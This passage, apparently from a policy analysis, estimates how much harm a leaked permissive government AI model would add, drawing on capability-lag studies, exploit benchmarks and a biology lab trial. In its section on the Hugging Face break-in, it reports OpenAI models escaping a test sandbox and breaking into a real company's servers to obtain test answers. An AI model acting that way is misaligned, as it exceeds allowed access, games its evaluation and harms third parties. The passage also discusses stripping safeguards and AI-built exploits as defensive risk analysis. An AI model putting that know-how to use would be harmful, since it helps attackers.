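Most attackers cannot steal the public version, so their alternative is a stripped open-weight model. In the earlier invented example, attackers succeed 12% of the time with the leaked model and 9% with a stripped open-weight one. If stripping took away 2% of the open-weight model's successes, its success rate without that loss would be about 9.2%. Stripping would then account for 0.2 of the 3 percentage points between the two models, and the leaked model's greater capability would account for the rest. If stripping took away 14.3%, the rate without that loss would be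 10.5%, and stripping would account for half the gap. These calculations assume that a drop in test scores means an equal drop in successful attacks, as the jailbreak tax estimate did.

The smaller share is more likely for a serious attacker. Attackers can stop stripping a model's safeguards once it does the task they have in mind, without continuing until it answers 93% of requests. They can also start with a model like GLM-5.2, which rarely refuses.

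Existing government variants are also probably not purpose-built in the way EdgeRunner recommends. Anthropic has said that Claude Gov refuses less in certain areas, which implies that it started with ordinary refusal training and kept some of it. A thief who wanted help with a nerve agent might have to strip Claude Gov's safeguards too, which could make the model less capable.

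## How many months ahead a leaked model would be

A leaked model's lead over open-weight models shrinks as those models improve. Researchers measure this lead by the capability lag, which is how long open-weight models take to match an earlier closed model on a given kind of task. For cyberattacks, estimates published since July 2026 range from about four to eight months. For biology, there is too little evidence to estimate the lag in months.

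### How to compute the lag

Analysts usually measure the lag by taking an open-weight model's score on a test, finding the first closed model that reached the same score, and counting the time between the two releases. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post covering 17 benchmarks, repeats this at score levels usually five percentage points apart. OpenAI's o1-preview came out on 12 September 2024 and DeepSeek R1 on 20 January 2025, so the lag is about 4.3 months at every level that o1-preview was the first closed model to reach and R1 was the first open-weight model to reach.

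This lag is the age of the closed models that open-weight models have just matched. To estimate the harm of a leak, an analyst needs to know how long open-weight models will take to match the leaked model. Nobody can measure that in advance, so the analyst has to use the past lag as an estimate. If the lag is growing, the leaked model will keep its lead for longer than that estimate.

### The UK institute's study of July 2026

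In July, the UK AI Security Institute released *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first public analysis of the lag. It found that recent open-weight models trailed the frontier by 4 to 7 months. The institute's internal tests had shown a lag of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

AISI used two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short tasks in skills such as cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). The easiest 18 needed a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest 8 needed at least ten years of security experience. Each model had five attempts per task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which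 was five months older.

The other test used cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. A range called "The Last Ones" has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a lag of just under seven months. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence than the short-task results because it has few ranges. It also could not tell whether models stalled because they lacked a hacking skill or because they lost track of a long task. The institute made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

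The open-weight models were cheaper to run. At advertised prices, a full run on the range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI ran the open-weight models elsewhere, so its actual costs may have differed.

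Cheap runs can make up for part of the lag. One Opus run costs as much as about 71 DeepSeek V4-Pro runs, and an attacker may need only one of them to work. But extra runs don't help if the model gets stuck at the same step every time.

### Kimi K3 against US models with safeguards off

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is the closest thing to a public test of a permissive variant against an open-weight model. It compares Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched on 16 July, with the leading US models run without their system-level safeguards. A thief with a government variant's weights would likewise be free of the safeguards that the public versions have.

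The match is not perfect, because refusal training was probably still in place. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published earlier the same month, used a similar setup and tested no model with its built-in refusals removed. A variant trained by its developer to refuse less might do a little better.

One of the tests, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The model has to build the most powerful attack it can from each. The most severe result is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker hijack the target. The leading US models achieved it on 20 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 on none. Kimi K3 did make partial progress, scoring 32% overall compared with 24% for GLM-5.2.

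These results provide success rates for the marginal-harm formula. For attacks that need full code execution on a target like V8, the success rate would be about 49% with the leaked model and close to zero with Kimi K3. The Kimi K3 figure is uncertain, because a model that succeeds 2% or 3% of the time could easily fail 41 times in a row.

On "The Last Ones", a simulated network attack, the leading US models reached step 28.5 on average and Kimi K3 reached step 17. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one run out of ten, while the best closed models had completed it in six and seven out of ten. The network has no active defenders, and its designers built in a route to completing the attack, so Kimi K3's one full success shows only that it can take over a small, weakly defended network on its own.

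### GLM-5.3 and later estimates

The assessment of Kimi K3 was out of date within weeks. In August, Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 and reported that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding and confirming software flaws. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, that was slightly better than Claude Mythos 5 (83.8%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (83.6%). On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, more than double GLM-5.2's score but well below Mythos 5 (78.0%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (76.5%).

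Mythos 5, the less restricted twin of Claude Fable 5, is a useful stand-in for a leaked variant. Baptista and Chen reported a timed comparison, also by Z.ai, on tasks that involved developing attacks. In the first two hours, GLM-5.3 finished 105 tasks and Mythos 5 finished 181. After six hours, the totals were 130 and 247. Mythos 5 gained more from the extra four hours, which suggests that its lead is larger on tasks that take longer.

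GLM-5.3 nearly matched the older Mythos Preview at building exploits. *SoK*, a review of AI in vulnerability research (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), cites an experiment by Fasano and colleagues in which GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 12% of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 14%. That difference could easily be chance. Mythos Preview came out in April, so GLM-5.3 was about four months behind on this task.

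Meanwhile the closed models kept improving. GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, so anyone with a stolen copy of it and its usual tools would again be far ahead of someone using GLM-5.3.

Later estimates measure different things. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many hacking benchmarks. Lbath and colleagues compared the dates when closed and open-weight models reached similar scores on twelve security benchmarks. The most recent estimate, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (3 December 2026), measures general ability.

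| Estimate | Open-weight model | Kind of test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, September | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| Barry, October | GLM-5.3 | Cyber index | 6 to 7 months |
| Lbath and colleagues, November | Several | Twelve security benchmarks | About 8 months (5.4 to 10.0) |
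| Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General index | 93 days |
| Raschka, December | Amazon Ergo | General index | 177 days |

Kimi K3.1 Pro may lag further behind in hacking than its general lag of 93 days suggests. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot removed hacking data before it released the weights.

But the removal may have left some of what Kimi K3 had learned about hacking, since Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more training on top. The company also reports that K3.1 Pro beat GPT-6 Astra on a test of coding agents, 65.7% to 58.2%, so an attacker with the skill to train it on hacking tasks would be starting with a model that already codes very well.

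### Why the estimates differ

How far a model is behind the frontier can vary by skill. GLM-5.3 is level with the frontier at finding flaws but months behind at exploiting them. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar to a model from December 2025 overall, but similar to one from February 2026 on cyber tasks. The difference was larger for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI (2026) placed about eight months behind overall and AISI placed five months behind on short cyber tasks.

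Open-weight models also tend to look better on public tests than on private ones. The LessWrong post found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't easily train on. Some of that difference may come from outside companies hosting the open-weight models badly. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show the same pattern in software engineering. The model scored 75.3% on a public benchmark, compared with 81.0% for GPT-5.5, but 41.7% on CAISI's private test, compared with 78.0% for GPT-5.5.

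When the frontier jumps suddenly, a small difference in score can change the lag a lot. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend. Suppose GLM-5.3 scores just below Mythos Preview but well above the best models of February. It is then four months behind the first closed model to match or beat it, but six months behind the last closed models it clearly surpassed. This may explain much of the disagreement between CAISI and Epoch AI.

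The result also depends on the date of the calculation. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. By 3 December the figure had risen to 93 days, because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model.

For a leak involving cyberattacks, 4 to 7 months is a reasonable central range. AISI's tests are private, so its result is harder to attribute to models being trained for the tests, and Epoch AI's later figure for GLM-5.3 falls within that range. An analyst might add a separate case of 8 or 10 months for long attacks.

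### Biology

None of these cyber figures can be applied to biology, and AISI warns against generalizing from its study to other abilities. For example, GLM-5.3 scored 30 points higher than GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, but its score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level biology, chemistry and physics, was 91.7%, almost the same as the 91.4% CAISI measured for GLM-5.2. GPQA scores are already close to the ceiling, so the test could miss some gains, but Z.ai's training for coding and hacking seems to have done little to improve the model's scientific ability.

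In OpenAI's August 2025 study, gpt-oss did worse in biology than the hosted model o3, even after OpenAI had trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible. The result doesn't show how many months behind gpt-oss was, and OpenAI developed both models.

CAISI also tested GLM-5.2 on sensitive biology questions, which it answered more often and in more detail than the US models did. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so this result measures the model's safeguards rather than its skill in biology. On general science, GLM-5.2 was close to the frontier, scoring 74.5% on a set of olympiad problems, compared with 79.0% for GPT-5.5 and 83.0% for Mythos Preview.

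On this evidence, the lag is probably short for textbook biology but unknown for practical help with laboratory work. The lag in laboratory help could become very long if developers of open-weight models start filtering dangerous biology out of their training data. An analyst should try several values for the lag, including zero and more than a year, and show how much the answer depends on the choice.

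### The exposure window

The lag counts from a model's release, but the model may leak much later. If open-weight models take seven months to match a model and it leaks when it is three months old, the thief has a lead for the remaining four:

exposure window = lag − age of the model when it leaks

If the model is older than the lag, the window is zero.

| Age when it leaks | Window with a 4-month lag | Window with a 7-month lag |
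|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 4 months | 7 months |
| 3 months | 1 month | 4 months |
| 6 months | 0 months | 1 month |

The window determines how many attempts count in the formula. The invented attackers from earlier succeed 12% of the time with the leaked model and 9% with a stripped open-weight one. If they make 250 attempts a month and each success does $100,000 of damage, the leak adds $750,000 of damage a month, or $3 million over a four-month window and $5.25 million over seven months. If the leaked model's advantage shrinks steadily to zero over the window instead of ending all at once, these totals fall by half.

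The variant's age should run from the date when closed models first reached its level of ability, so a variant that was already behind the frontier at release starts with a positive age. If the government's own training made the variant better at some task, open-weight models may take longer to match it there.

The window can also differ between attackers. A thief may spend the first weeks of the window getting the model to run. Criminals may also keep using the leaked model after an equally good open-weight one appears, because they haven't noticed the new model or can't yet run it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) distinguishes the lag between release dates from the time an attacker needs to obtain an adequate substitute.

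Adoption can be slow. Lbath and colleagues report that open-weight systems first found real software flaws without human help about 10 months after the first AI system of any kind did. They took nearly 14 months to reach an expert's accuracy. The researchers consider these figures upper bounds, since someone may have used the models this way earlier without reporting it.

A leaked model would give some attackers no head start. If an intelligence service can reliably jailbreak a public model as capable as the leaked one, it doesn't need to wait for an open-weight model to catch up.

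### How old the government's models are

There is little public evidence on how old the models on classified networks are, and the best clue comes from an unclassified network. When ChatGPT Mil went live on 31 August 2026, it reportedly ran GPT-5.4 Terra, although OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 in July. GPT-5.4 was already available in April, so that generation was at least four months old at the launch. If classified networks get new models no faster, an age of three to six months is more realistic than zero, and the exposure window for a cyber leak would be between zero and four months.

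The age of Claude Gov is especially uncertain. Anthropic can't alter a model after deployment, so the deployed model ages until the customer installs a newer version. If the Pentagon hasn't installed a new version since the administration's February order to stop using Anthropic's products, a copy stolen in December would be more than nine months old and would have no lead left, even assuming a seven-month lag.

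Other government users can get newer models, such as Claude Mythos 5.2 through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. A model from a program like that could be almost new when it leaks.

### Whether the lag will hold

AISI's figures suggest that the cyber lag shortened between 2025 and mid-2026, while the general lag seems to have grown slightly. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that the general lag has averaged four months since January, up from three in Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate.

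AISI cautioned in July that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. GLM-5.3 largely repeated it in August. Z.ai built the model by fine-tuning GLM-5.2 on a larger and more varied set of simulated tasks, rather than training a new model from scratch, and its ability to build exploits improved more than the company had intended. An exposure window can therefore end with little warning. A state with good AI researchers could also train an open-weight model this way in private, which would make its lag shorter than the public figures suggest.

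Restrictions on closed models may also hold back open-weight models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so poorly on exploits. One plausible reason is that a developer who trains on a closed model's answers has little to copy where classifiers block them. A leaked permissive model would supply the missing answers. If open-weight developers trained on them, the leak could shorten open-weight models' lag for everyone, including attackers who never had the leaked model.

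The lag will likely remain longest on the hardest tasks. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, from the security lab Irregular, reports tests of the model on three increasingly difficult sets of problems. Kimi K3 did well on short technical tasks and became the first open-weight model to solve one of the lab's multi-stage attack scenarios. Closed models had first solved those scenarios in early 2026. On open-ended research into real software, Kimi K3 made some progress but solved nothing.

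Irregular thinks the remaining gap has more to do with reliability over a long task than with knowledge of hacking. If the 32 steps of "The Last Ones" were independent and equally hard, a model that finished one run in ten, like Kimi K3, would succeed at about 93% of steps, and a model that finished seven in ten would succeed at about 99%. Real steps vary in difficulty, and models often stall at a particular one, but the calculation shows how open-weight models could nearly catch up on short tests and still complete far fewer long attacks. Estimates should therefore use a longer lag for an attacker who needs the model to work alone for hours than for one who can step in whenever it gets stuck.

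## Whether extra capability becomes extra harm

The marginal-harm formula uses success rates for real attacks, but a model's test scores measure only part of what a real attack requires. In biology, a large laboratory trial found no clear advantage for novices who used AI. In hacking, models have built working exploits cheaply and broken into a real company, but there is much less evidence on how much additional damage criminals do with them.

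### The laboratory trial with 153 novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with hands-on laboratory work. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked in a laboratory in Massachusetts for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI, but nobody taught them the laboratory procedures or told them which materials to choose.

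The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The AI group did better on four of the trial's five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant across all participants. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55.3% of the internet group. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, that difference was larger and statistically significant. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed.

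#### Why the trial doesn't rule out an effect

Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Because so few people completed them, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The researchers later pooled the results from all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32, with a range of 0.69 to 2.35. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, a ratio of 1.32 would raise that to 8.7%, a gain of 2.1 percentage points, which the trial was too small to detect. A ratio of 2.35 would add 8.9 points.

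These percentages measure success at laboratory tasks, not at a biological attack. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and did not ask anyone to combine the tasks into a complete project. A real attacker would have to do much more, so the chance of success would be far lower in both groups.

#### What it leaves open about a leaked model

The trial can't show what late-2026 models would do. Its participants mostly used models from the first half of 2025, which often gave them wrong DNA sequences and materials. Hong and colleagues point out that newer tools built for biology make fewer of these mistakes, and caution against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

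It also can't show what trained users would do, since the researchers excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. They suspect that novices often can't tell when an answer is wrong or think of the right follow-up question. A trained biologist might get much more from the same model. The novices' habits may also have affected the results. About 40% of the AI group never gave a model a picture of their work, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But the people who used AI most did no better at growing cells than those who used it least.

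On the other hand, if the leaked model were no better than the ones in the trial, the trial probably overstates what a leak would add, because the comparison group had no AI, not even a jailbroken model or one stripped of its safeguards.

### Exploits built from published patches

Cyberattacks don't require lab work such as keeping cells alive, so a model's output can be much closer to a finished attack than it can in biology. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested how well Anthropic's models could turn published security fixes into working attacks. An N-day is a publicly known flaw that remains on some devices because their owners haven't installed the fix. Attackers can study what the fix changed to work out what the flaw was.

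This used to take experts weeks. In 2017, for example, the WannaCry ransomware struck 59 days after Microsoft released the fix for the flaw it used, so careful organizations had time to update.

Xiao and colleagues compared Mythos Preview with Anthropic's public models, whose safeguards they had switched off. The comparison helps estimate the harm of a leak, because a public model without safeguards is roughly what an attacker would have with a perfect jailbreak. Opus 4.8 was the best of the public models.

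| Result | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 without safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Crashed Firefox's JavaScript engine | 14 of 18 flaws | 11 of 18 |
| Ran its own code in the engine | 8 of 18 | 2 of 18 |
| Crashed Windows | 18 of 21 | 15 of 21 |
| Took full control of Windows | 8 of 21 | 0 of 21 |

Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 were close at causing crashes, but Mythos Preview was far better at turning crashes into the full exploits that attackers usually need. If Mythos Preview had leaked in June 2026 and the best alternative had been a perfectly jailbroken Opus 4.8, the leak would have raised the success rate at this second step by 33 percentage points for Firefox and 38 for Windows.

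Mythos Preview was also fast and cheap. It built its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each.

The tests left out much of a real attack. The Firefox tests used only the browser's JavaScript engine, without the protections in the rest of the browser. The Windows flaws are useful only to someone who can already run programs on the victim's computer. Xiao and colleagues also note that attackers have to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

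#### Epoch AI's test with GLM-5.3

By October, attackers could do some of this with a model that anyone can download. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 the fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model compromised all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October. Unlike Anthropic's test, this one used the whole browser. A Firefox user who visited the attacker's web page would have lost a file from their computer without clicking on anything.

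Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. The researchers described the work as a security exercise, and neither Z.ai nor any other provider they used blocked it. Attacking the most recent versions also required a second, unpublished flaw. Mozilla fixed that flaw on 27 October after the researchers reported it, which should make similar attacks harder.

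This result means a leak would add much less to attacks on Firefox. Someone who stole Mythos Preview in October could instead have used GLM-5.3 without stealing anything.

Chrome may be different, because similar attacks on it failed even though the team spent around $100,000 on computing. A leaked model that could break into Chrome would give criminals a capability that GLM-5.3 apparently lacks, and Chrome is a valuable target. But Ament and colleagues don't treat the failure as strong evidence that Chrome is safe from open-weight models, since better prompts or a newer model might succeed.

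### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's accidental attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the closest public case to a permissive model attacking a real company. OpenAI had reduced its models' refusals to measure how well they could hack. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes how the models broke out of the test environment, got onto the open internet, and entered Hugging Face's servers on 11 July to find the test's answers. They reached the live database that held those answers.

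Hugging Face shut the models out two days later. It disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. On 21 July, OpenAI confirmed that its own models had done it. It identified them as GPT-5.6 Sol and an even more capable unreleased model. OpenAI expects such incidents to become more common as models get better at hacking.

The incident is strong evidence that models with reduced refusals can get into a real company's systems when nobody has told them to attack that company. Together with the 2025 espionage campaign that used Claude Code, it makes it hard to argue that AI hacking works only in tests. People heard about this incident because the attack worked, so it doesn't show how often such attacks would succeed. The damage depends on what the attacker is after. These models were looking for test answers, but a criminal with the same access might have stolen or destroyed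 data.

*With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* (Thallam, 2026) argues that recent testing failures at AI companies happened because the test environments were faulty, not because the models outsmarted their keepers, and that years-old cybersecurity standards could have prevented those faults. Faulty test environments may well explain how OpenAI's models reached the internet, but they explain little about how the models then got into Hugging Face, which had no part in building the test environment. Someone who stole a model would not need a faulty test environment, because they would connect the model to the internet on purpose.

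Hugging Face's response is more reassuring. The company noticed the intruder and removed it within two days, with help from GLM-5.2. But Hugging Face is a technology company with staff who could set up an AI model to defend it. A small hospital without such staff might not notice an intruder for weeks.

### The dispute over a leaked Mythos

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, some commentators thought a leak would be catastrophic. Rob Wiblin, host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, said three days later that if criminals or hostile states got hold of the model, "it would be an actual disaster". The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that it would show attackers unknown flaws in essentially all software, and that the result "would be chaos".

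Nathan Lambert, who had estimated the cost of running Mythos in April, came to disagree strongly. In early October he wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released the model's weights. He expected more attacks, but thought the result would look "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk". His main evidence was GLM-5.3, a model of similar ability. Its weights had been public for over a month, and he saw little public evidence that much had changed.

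Later that month, a wave of serious software flaws led Lambert to reconsider. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), published on 30 October, quotes his earlier argument along with Wiblin and Mowshowitz. He still largely stood by his argument but was nervous, and was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. He now expected that the industry would have to change how it works with software, at considerable expense. He called Mowshowitz's warning more reasonable than the others, but thought the chaos had so far been confined to companies that run large digital products.

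This disagreement is partly about words, because none of the quoted predictions defines a disaster by the number of attacks or the amount of money involved. People who disagree can therefore look at the same autumn and each feel vindicated. Lambert's concession narrows the gap further, since a period of expensive turbulence is not far from mild chaos.

Acceleration can also do a lot of harm. If Mythos Preview had leaked in April, attackers would have had a model of that kind nearly five months before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. If such a model added $1 billion of damage a month (an invented figure), the leak would have added nearly $5 billion, even though attackers would have reached the same monthly rate by September without it.

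### What happened after GLM-5.3's release

GLM-5.3 built complete exploits almost as often as Mythos Preview and had weak safeguards, so its release is a partial natural experiment. If a leaked Mythos would have led to many successful attacks within weeks, GLM-5.3 should have led to at least some. The comparison could understate the danger of a leak in April for two reasons.

Defenders had a head start by August. According to Fasano and colleagues, companies in Project Glasswing had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Attackers with the same model in April could have looked for those flaws before anyone had fixed them. The quiet weeks after GLM-5.3's release are therefore better evidence about a leak today than about one in April.

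The other is that GLM-5.3 still trailed the best closed models across the wider set of hacking tests that Barry used, so a leaked frontier model might succeed at attacks that GLM-5.3 can't carry out.

#### The wave of October 2026

The quiet ended in the third week of October. In *Is this the new cyber normal?*, Silcock (2026) listed a week of serious flaws and break-ins. The largest was PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, a programming language many websites use. They let an attacker run code on a website's server. News of the flaws leaked before the fix was ready, and attackers were exploiting them by the time the fix came out. Silcock, a blogger who disclaims security expertise, cites an estimate that the flaws affected more than 70% of the internet.

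In the same month GitLab, which makes software for managing code, fixed a 12-year-old flaw with the maximum severity score of 10 (The Hacker News, *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE*, 2026). Someone tried to exploit it on a server belonging to Alpine Linux, a free operating system. Alpine rebuilt the server and discovered that updating GitLab had not been enough, because the flaw was also in Ruby, the programming language GitLab uses (The Hacker News, *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw*, 2026).

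The wave would probably have happened even if Z.ai had kept GLM-5.3's weights private. Two security companies, Calif and Wiz, independently found the PHP flaws using closed models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, and were trying to get them fixed. The wave is evidence that strong AI models are uncovering many dangerous flaws at once, but it is much weaker evidence about what happens when criminals get such a model.

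People also disagree about how bad PHP2Shell was. Some critics told readers to expect less from AI-written exploits, because they sometimes depend on a second weakness that few real servers have. But the history of one of the two flaws suggests that AI made a difference. A security audit found the flaw in 2024, and the PHP Foundation left it unfixed, partly because nobody could work out how to exploit it. Software developers have probably set aside many other flaws for the same reason, and a model that can turn them into working attacks makes them much more dangerous.

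#### Why the lack of a visible disaster is weak evidence

Lambert's argument in early October relied on about five weeks of data. Criminals need time to download a new model, build tools around it and plan attacks. Some victims take months to discover a break-in, and spies have strong reason to keep their victims from ever discovering one.

Even when an attack is public, it may not be clear which model the attacker used. Hugging Face announced that it had been broken into without knowing that OpenAI's models were behind it, and a criminal would not have come forward as OpenAI did. The number of attacks that used GLM-5.3 is therefore probably higher than the number publicly attributed to it, perhaps much higher.

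A rough calculation shows that a short period without a disaster should change an analyst's mind only slightly. Suppose the analyst initially gives the pessimists a 50% chance of being right, and the chance of a publicly visible disaster within five weeks is 20% if they are right and 2% if they are wrong. After five weeks without a disaster, the pessimists' chance of being right falls only to about 45%. If the 20% had been 60%, as it might be over a longer period, it would fall to about 29%. These numbers are invented, but a pessimist who expected a disaster almost immediately should clearly update more than one who expected it within a year.

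The evidence is weakest for rare catastrophes. A model could double the yearly chance of a deadly attack on a power grid from 0.1% to 0.2%, and several years would probably still pass without such an attack.

### What else limits attackers

A better model increases harm only if the rest of the attack works too. Suppose a leaked model builds a working exploit for 44% of flaws and the best alternative does so for 11%, as in Anthropic's Firefox test. If the attacker delivers half of the exploits to a victim, and a fifth of those lead to a payout, the overall success rates are 4.4% and 1.1%. The leak adds 3.3 percentage points, a tenth of the 33-point gap in the test. If the leaked model were also better at delivering exploits or avoiding detection, it would add more.

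Delivery is a serious obstacle for some attacks. The Firefox attack in Epoch AI's study works only if the victim visits the attacker's page, so a criminal has to lure people there or take over a site they already use. Delivery is much easier when the flaw is in a server that anyone on the internet can reach, as with the GitLab flaw.

Skill still matters, though less than it did. Xiao and colleagues seem too optimistic about amateurs when they write that one person with "no specialized expertise" could turn a month of fixes into exploits in an afternoon. Anthropic's security researchers built the system that the models worked in, and Ament and colleagues spent over $100,000 on their Firefox research, including preliminary tests and a realistic test environment, before they could run attacks for $1,000 each. But the setup only has to be built once. A skilled attacker could then sell or publish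 it, just as hobbyists publish models stripped of their safeguards, and amateurs would need much less skill.

Once the setup exists, money is a weak limit on a gang that can spend $1,000 or $2,000 on an exploit and extort far more from a single company. The cost of running a large stolen model all day is a bigger obstacle, especially when a cheaper open-weight model can do the same job.

How quickly defenders install fixes may matter most. Mozilla and Google now update their browsers every week. If a fix reaches users seven days after it becomes public, an attacker who takes a month to build an exploit is too late to attack anyone who updates on time. An attacker whose open-weight model builds the exploit in 12 hours has six and a half days to use it. A leaked model that takes one hour would give the attacker 11 more hours. Open-weight models therefore already create most of the danger from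 faster exploits, at least for the flaws they can handle.

Many defenders patch far more slowly than browser makers. Xiao and colleagues single out industrial control systems and medical devices, which may have to wait for a scheduled shutdown or for the manufacturer to approve a fix. Attackers have months to exploit a known flaw in such equipment, so a leaked model's speed gives them little advantage. The model could still matter if it can build exploits that open-weight models can't, and each successful attack might do far more damage than the theft of a file through someone's browser.

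## What government training data and tuning would add

The estimate so far treats a government variant as a public model that refuses less. But a developer could also train a variant on government data, and a thief might then get something they could not get from a jailbreak or an open-weight model. The added harm depends on what the model learned and who stole it.

### Four things a variant might contain

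A variant might have memorized secrets, such as an informant's name or a passage from a classified report. It might have specialized skills in reading intelligence documents, understanding dialects, choosing military targets or hacking, and it might have learned to comply with more requests. It might also help someone infer how the government operates and where the government's AI system is weak.

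| What the model learned | Value to a criminal | Value to a rival state | Kind of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret facts | Low, unless they include passwords or unpublished software flaws | Possibly very high | Mostly a loss of secrets |
| Specialized skills | Some for hacking, little for the rest | Some, if its own models lack them | Added attack capability |
| Habits of compliance | Low, because stripped models are easy to get | Close to zero | Added attack capability, usually small |
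| Clues about the government | Low, apart from fraud against agencies | High while the agency still uses the model | A loss of secrets that can also help someone attack the government |

The marginal-harm formula covers attacks, so it misses most of the harm from leaked secrets. If a rival state learns an informant's name, the informant may die, even though nobody has become better at hacking or making weapons. An analyst should report such losses separately. A password or an unpublished software flaw is an exception, because it directly raises L, the success rate with the leaked model.

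What a leak would reveal about the model's weaknesses is harder to classify. A rival state with a stolen copy could privately work out what kinds of misleading reports fool the model, then plant such reports where American analysts will feed them to it. But the model probably shares many of these weaknesses with its public version, which the rival can already study. Only the weaknesses that the government's tuning introduced count toward the marginal harm.

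### Documents in the prompt and documents in the weights

When an analyst gives a model a classified report to summarize, the model's weights don't change, so it keeps nothing from the report after the conversation ends. Someone who stole the weights after years of this use would get none of the documents.

Training changes a model's weights so that the model becomes more likely to produce text like the training documents, and it may memorize some passages. A model can work with secrets every day without containing any, as long as nobody trains it on them. Fortune (2026) reported that ChatGPT Mil keeps its data within its own environment and does not use it to train OpenAI's models.

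Documents from prompts can still leak from the system around the model. An intruder with a stolen login might read saved conversations or search a connected database, so the danger depends on what the agency has connected. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a U.S. official complained to DefenseScoop that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal, could not work inside an email inbox or run agents. Those restrictions also limit what an intruder could reach. The agency would lose the same saved documents if it used an ordinary model, so they add little to the marginal harm of a permissive variant.

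### What is public about training on military data

#### The plan to train on classified data

In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing secure sites where AI companies could train military versions of their models on classified data. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* says the work would happen in accredited data centers. The Pentagon would still own the data, and company staff would need security clearances to see it. The Pentagon wanted to test the idea on unclassified data first. At the time, models could read classified data but not learn from it.

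Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* and OODA Loop's *The Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data* both relied on the original report, which cited a defense official. It is unclear whether any of this training has begun.

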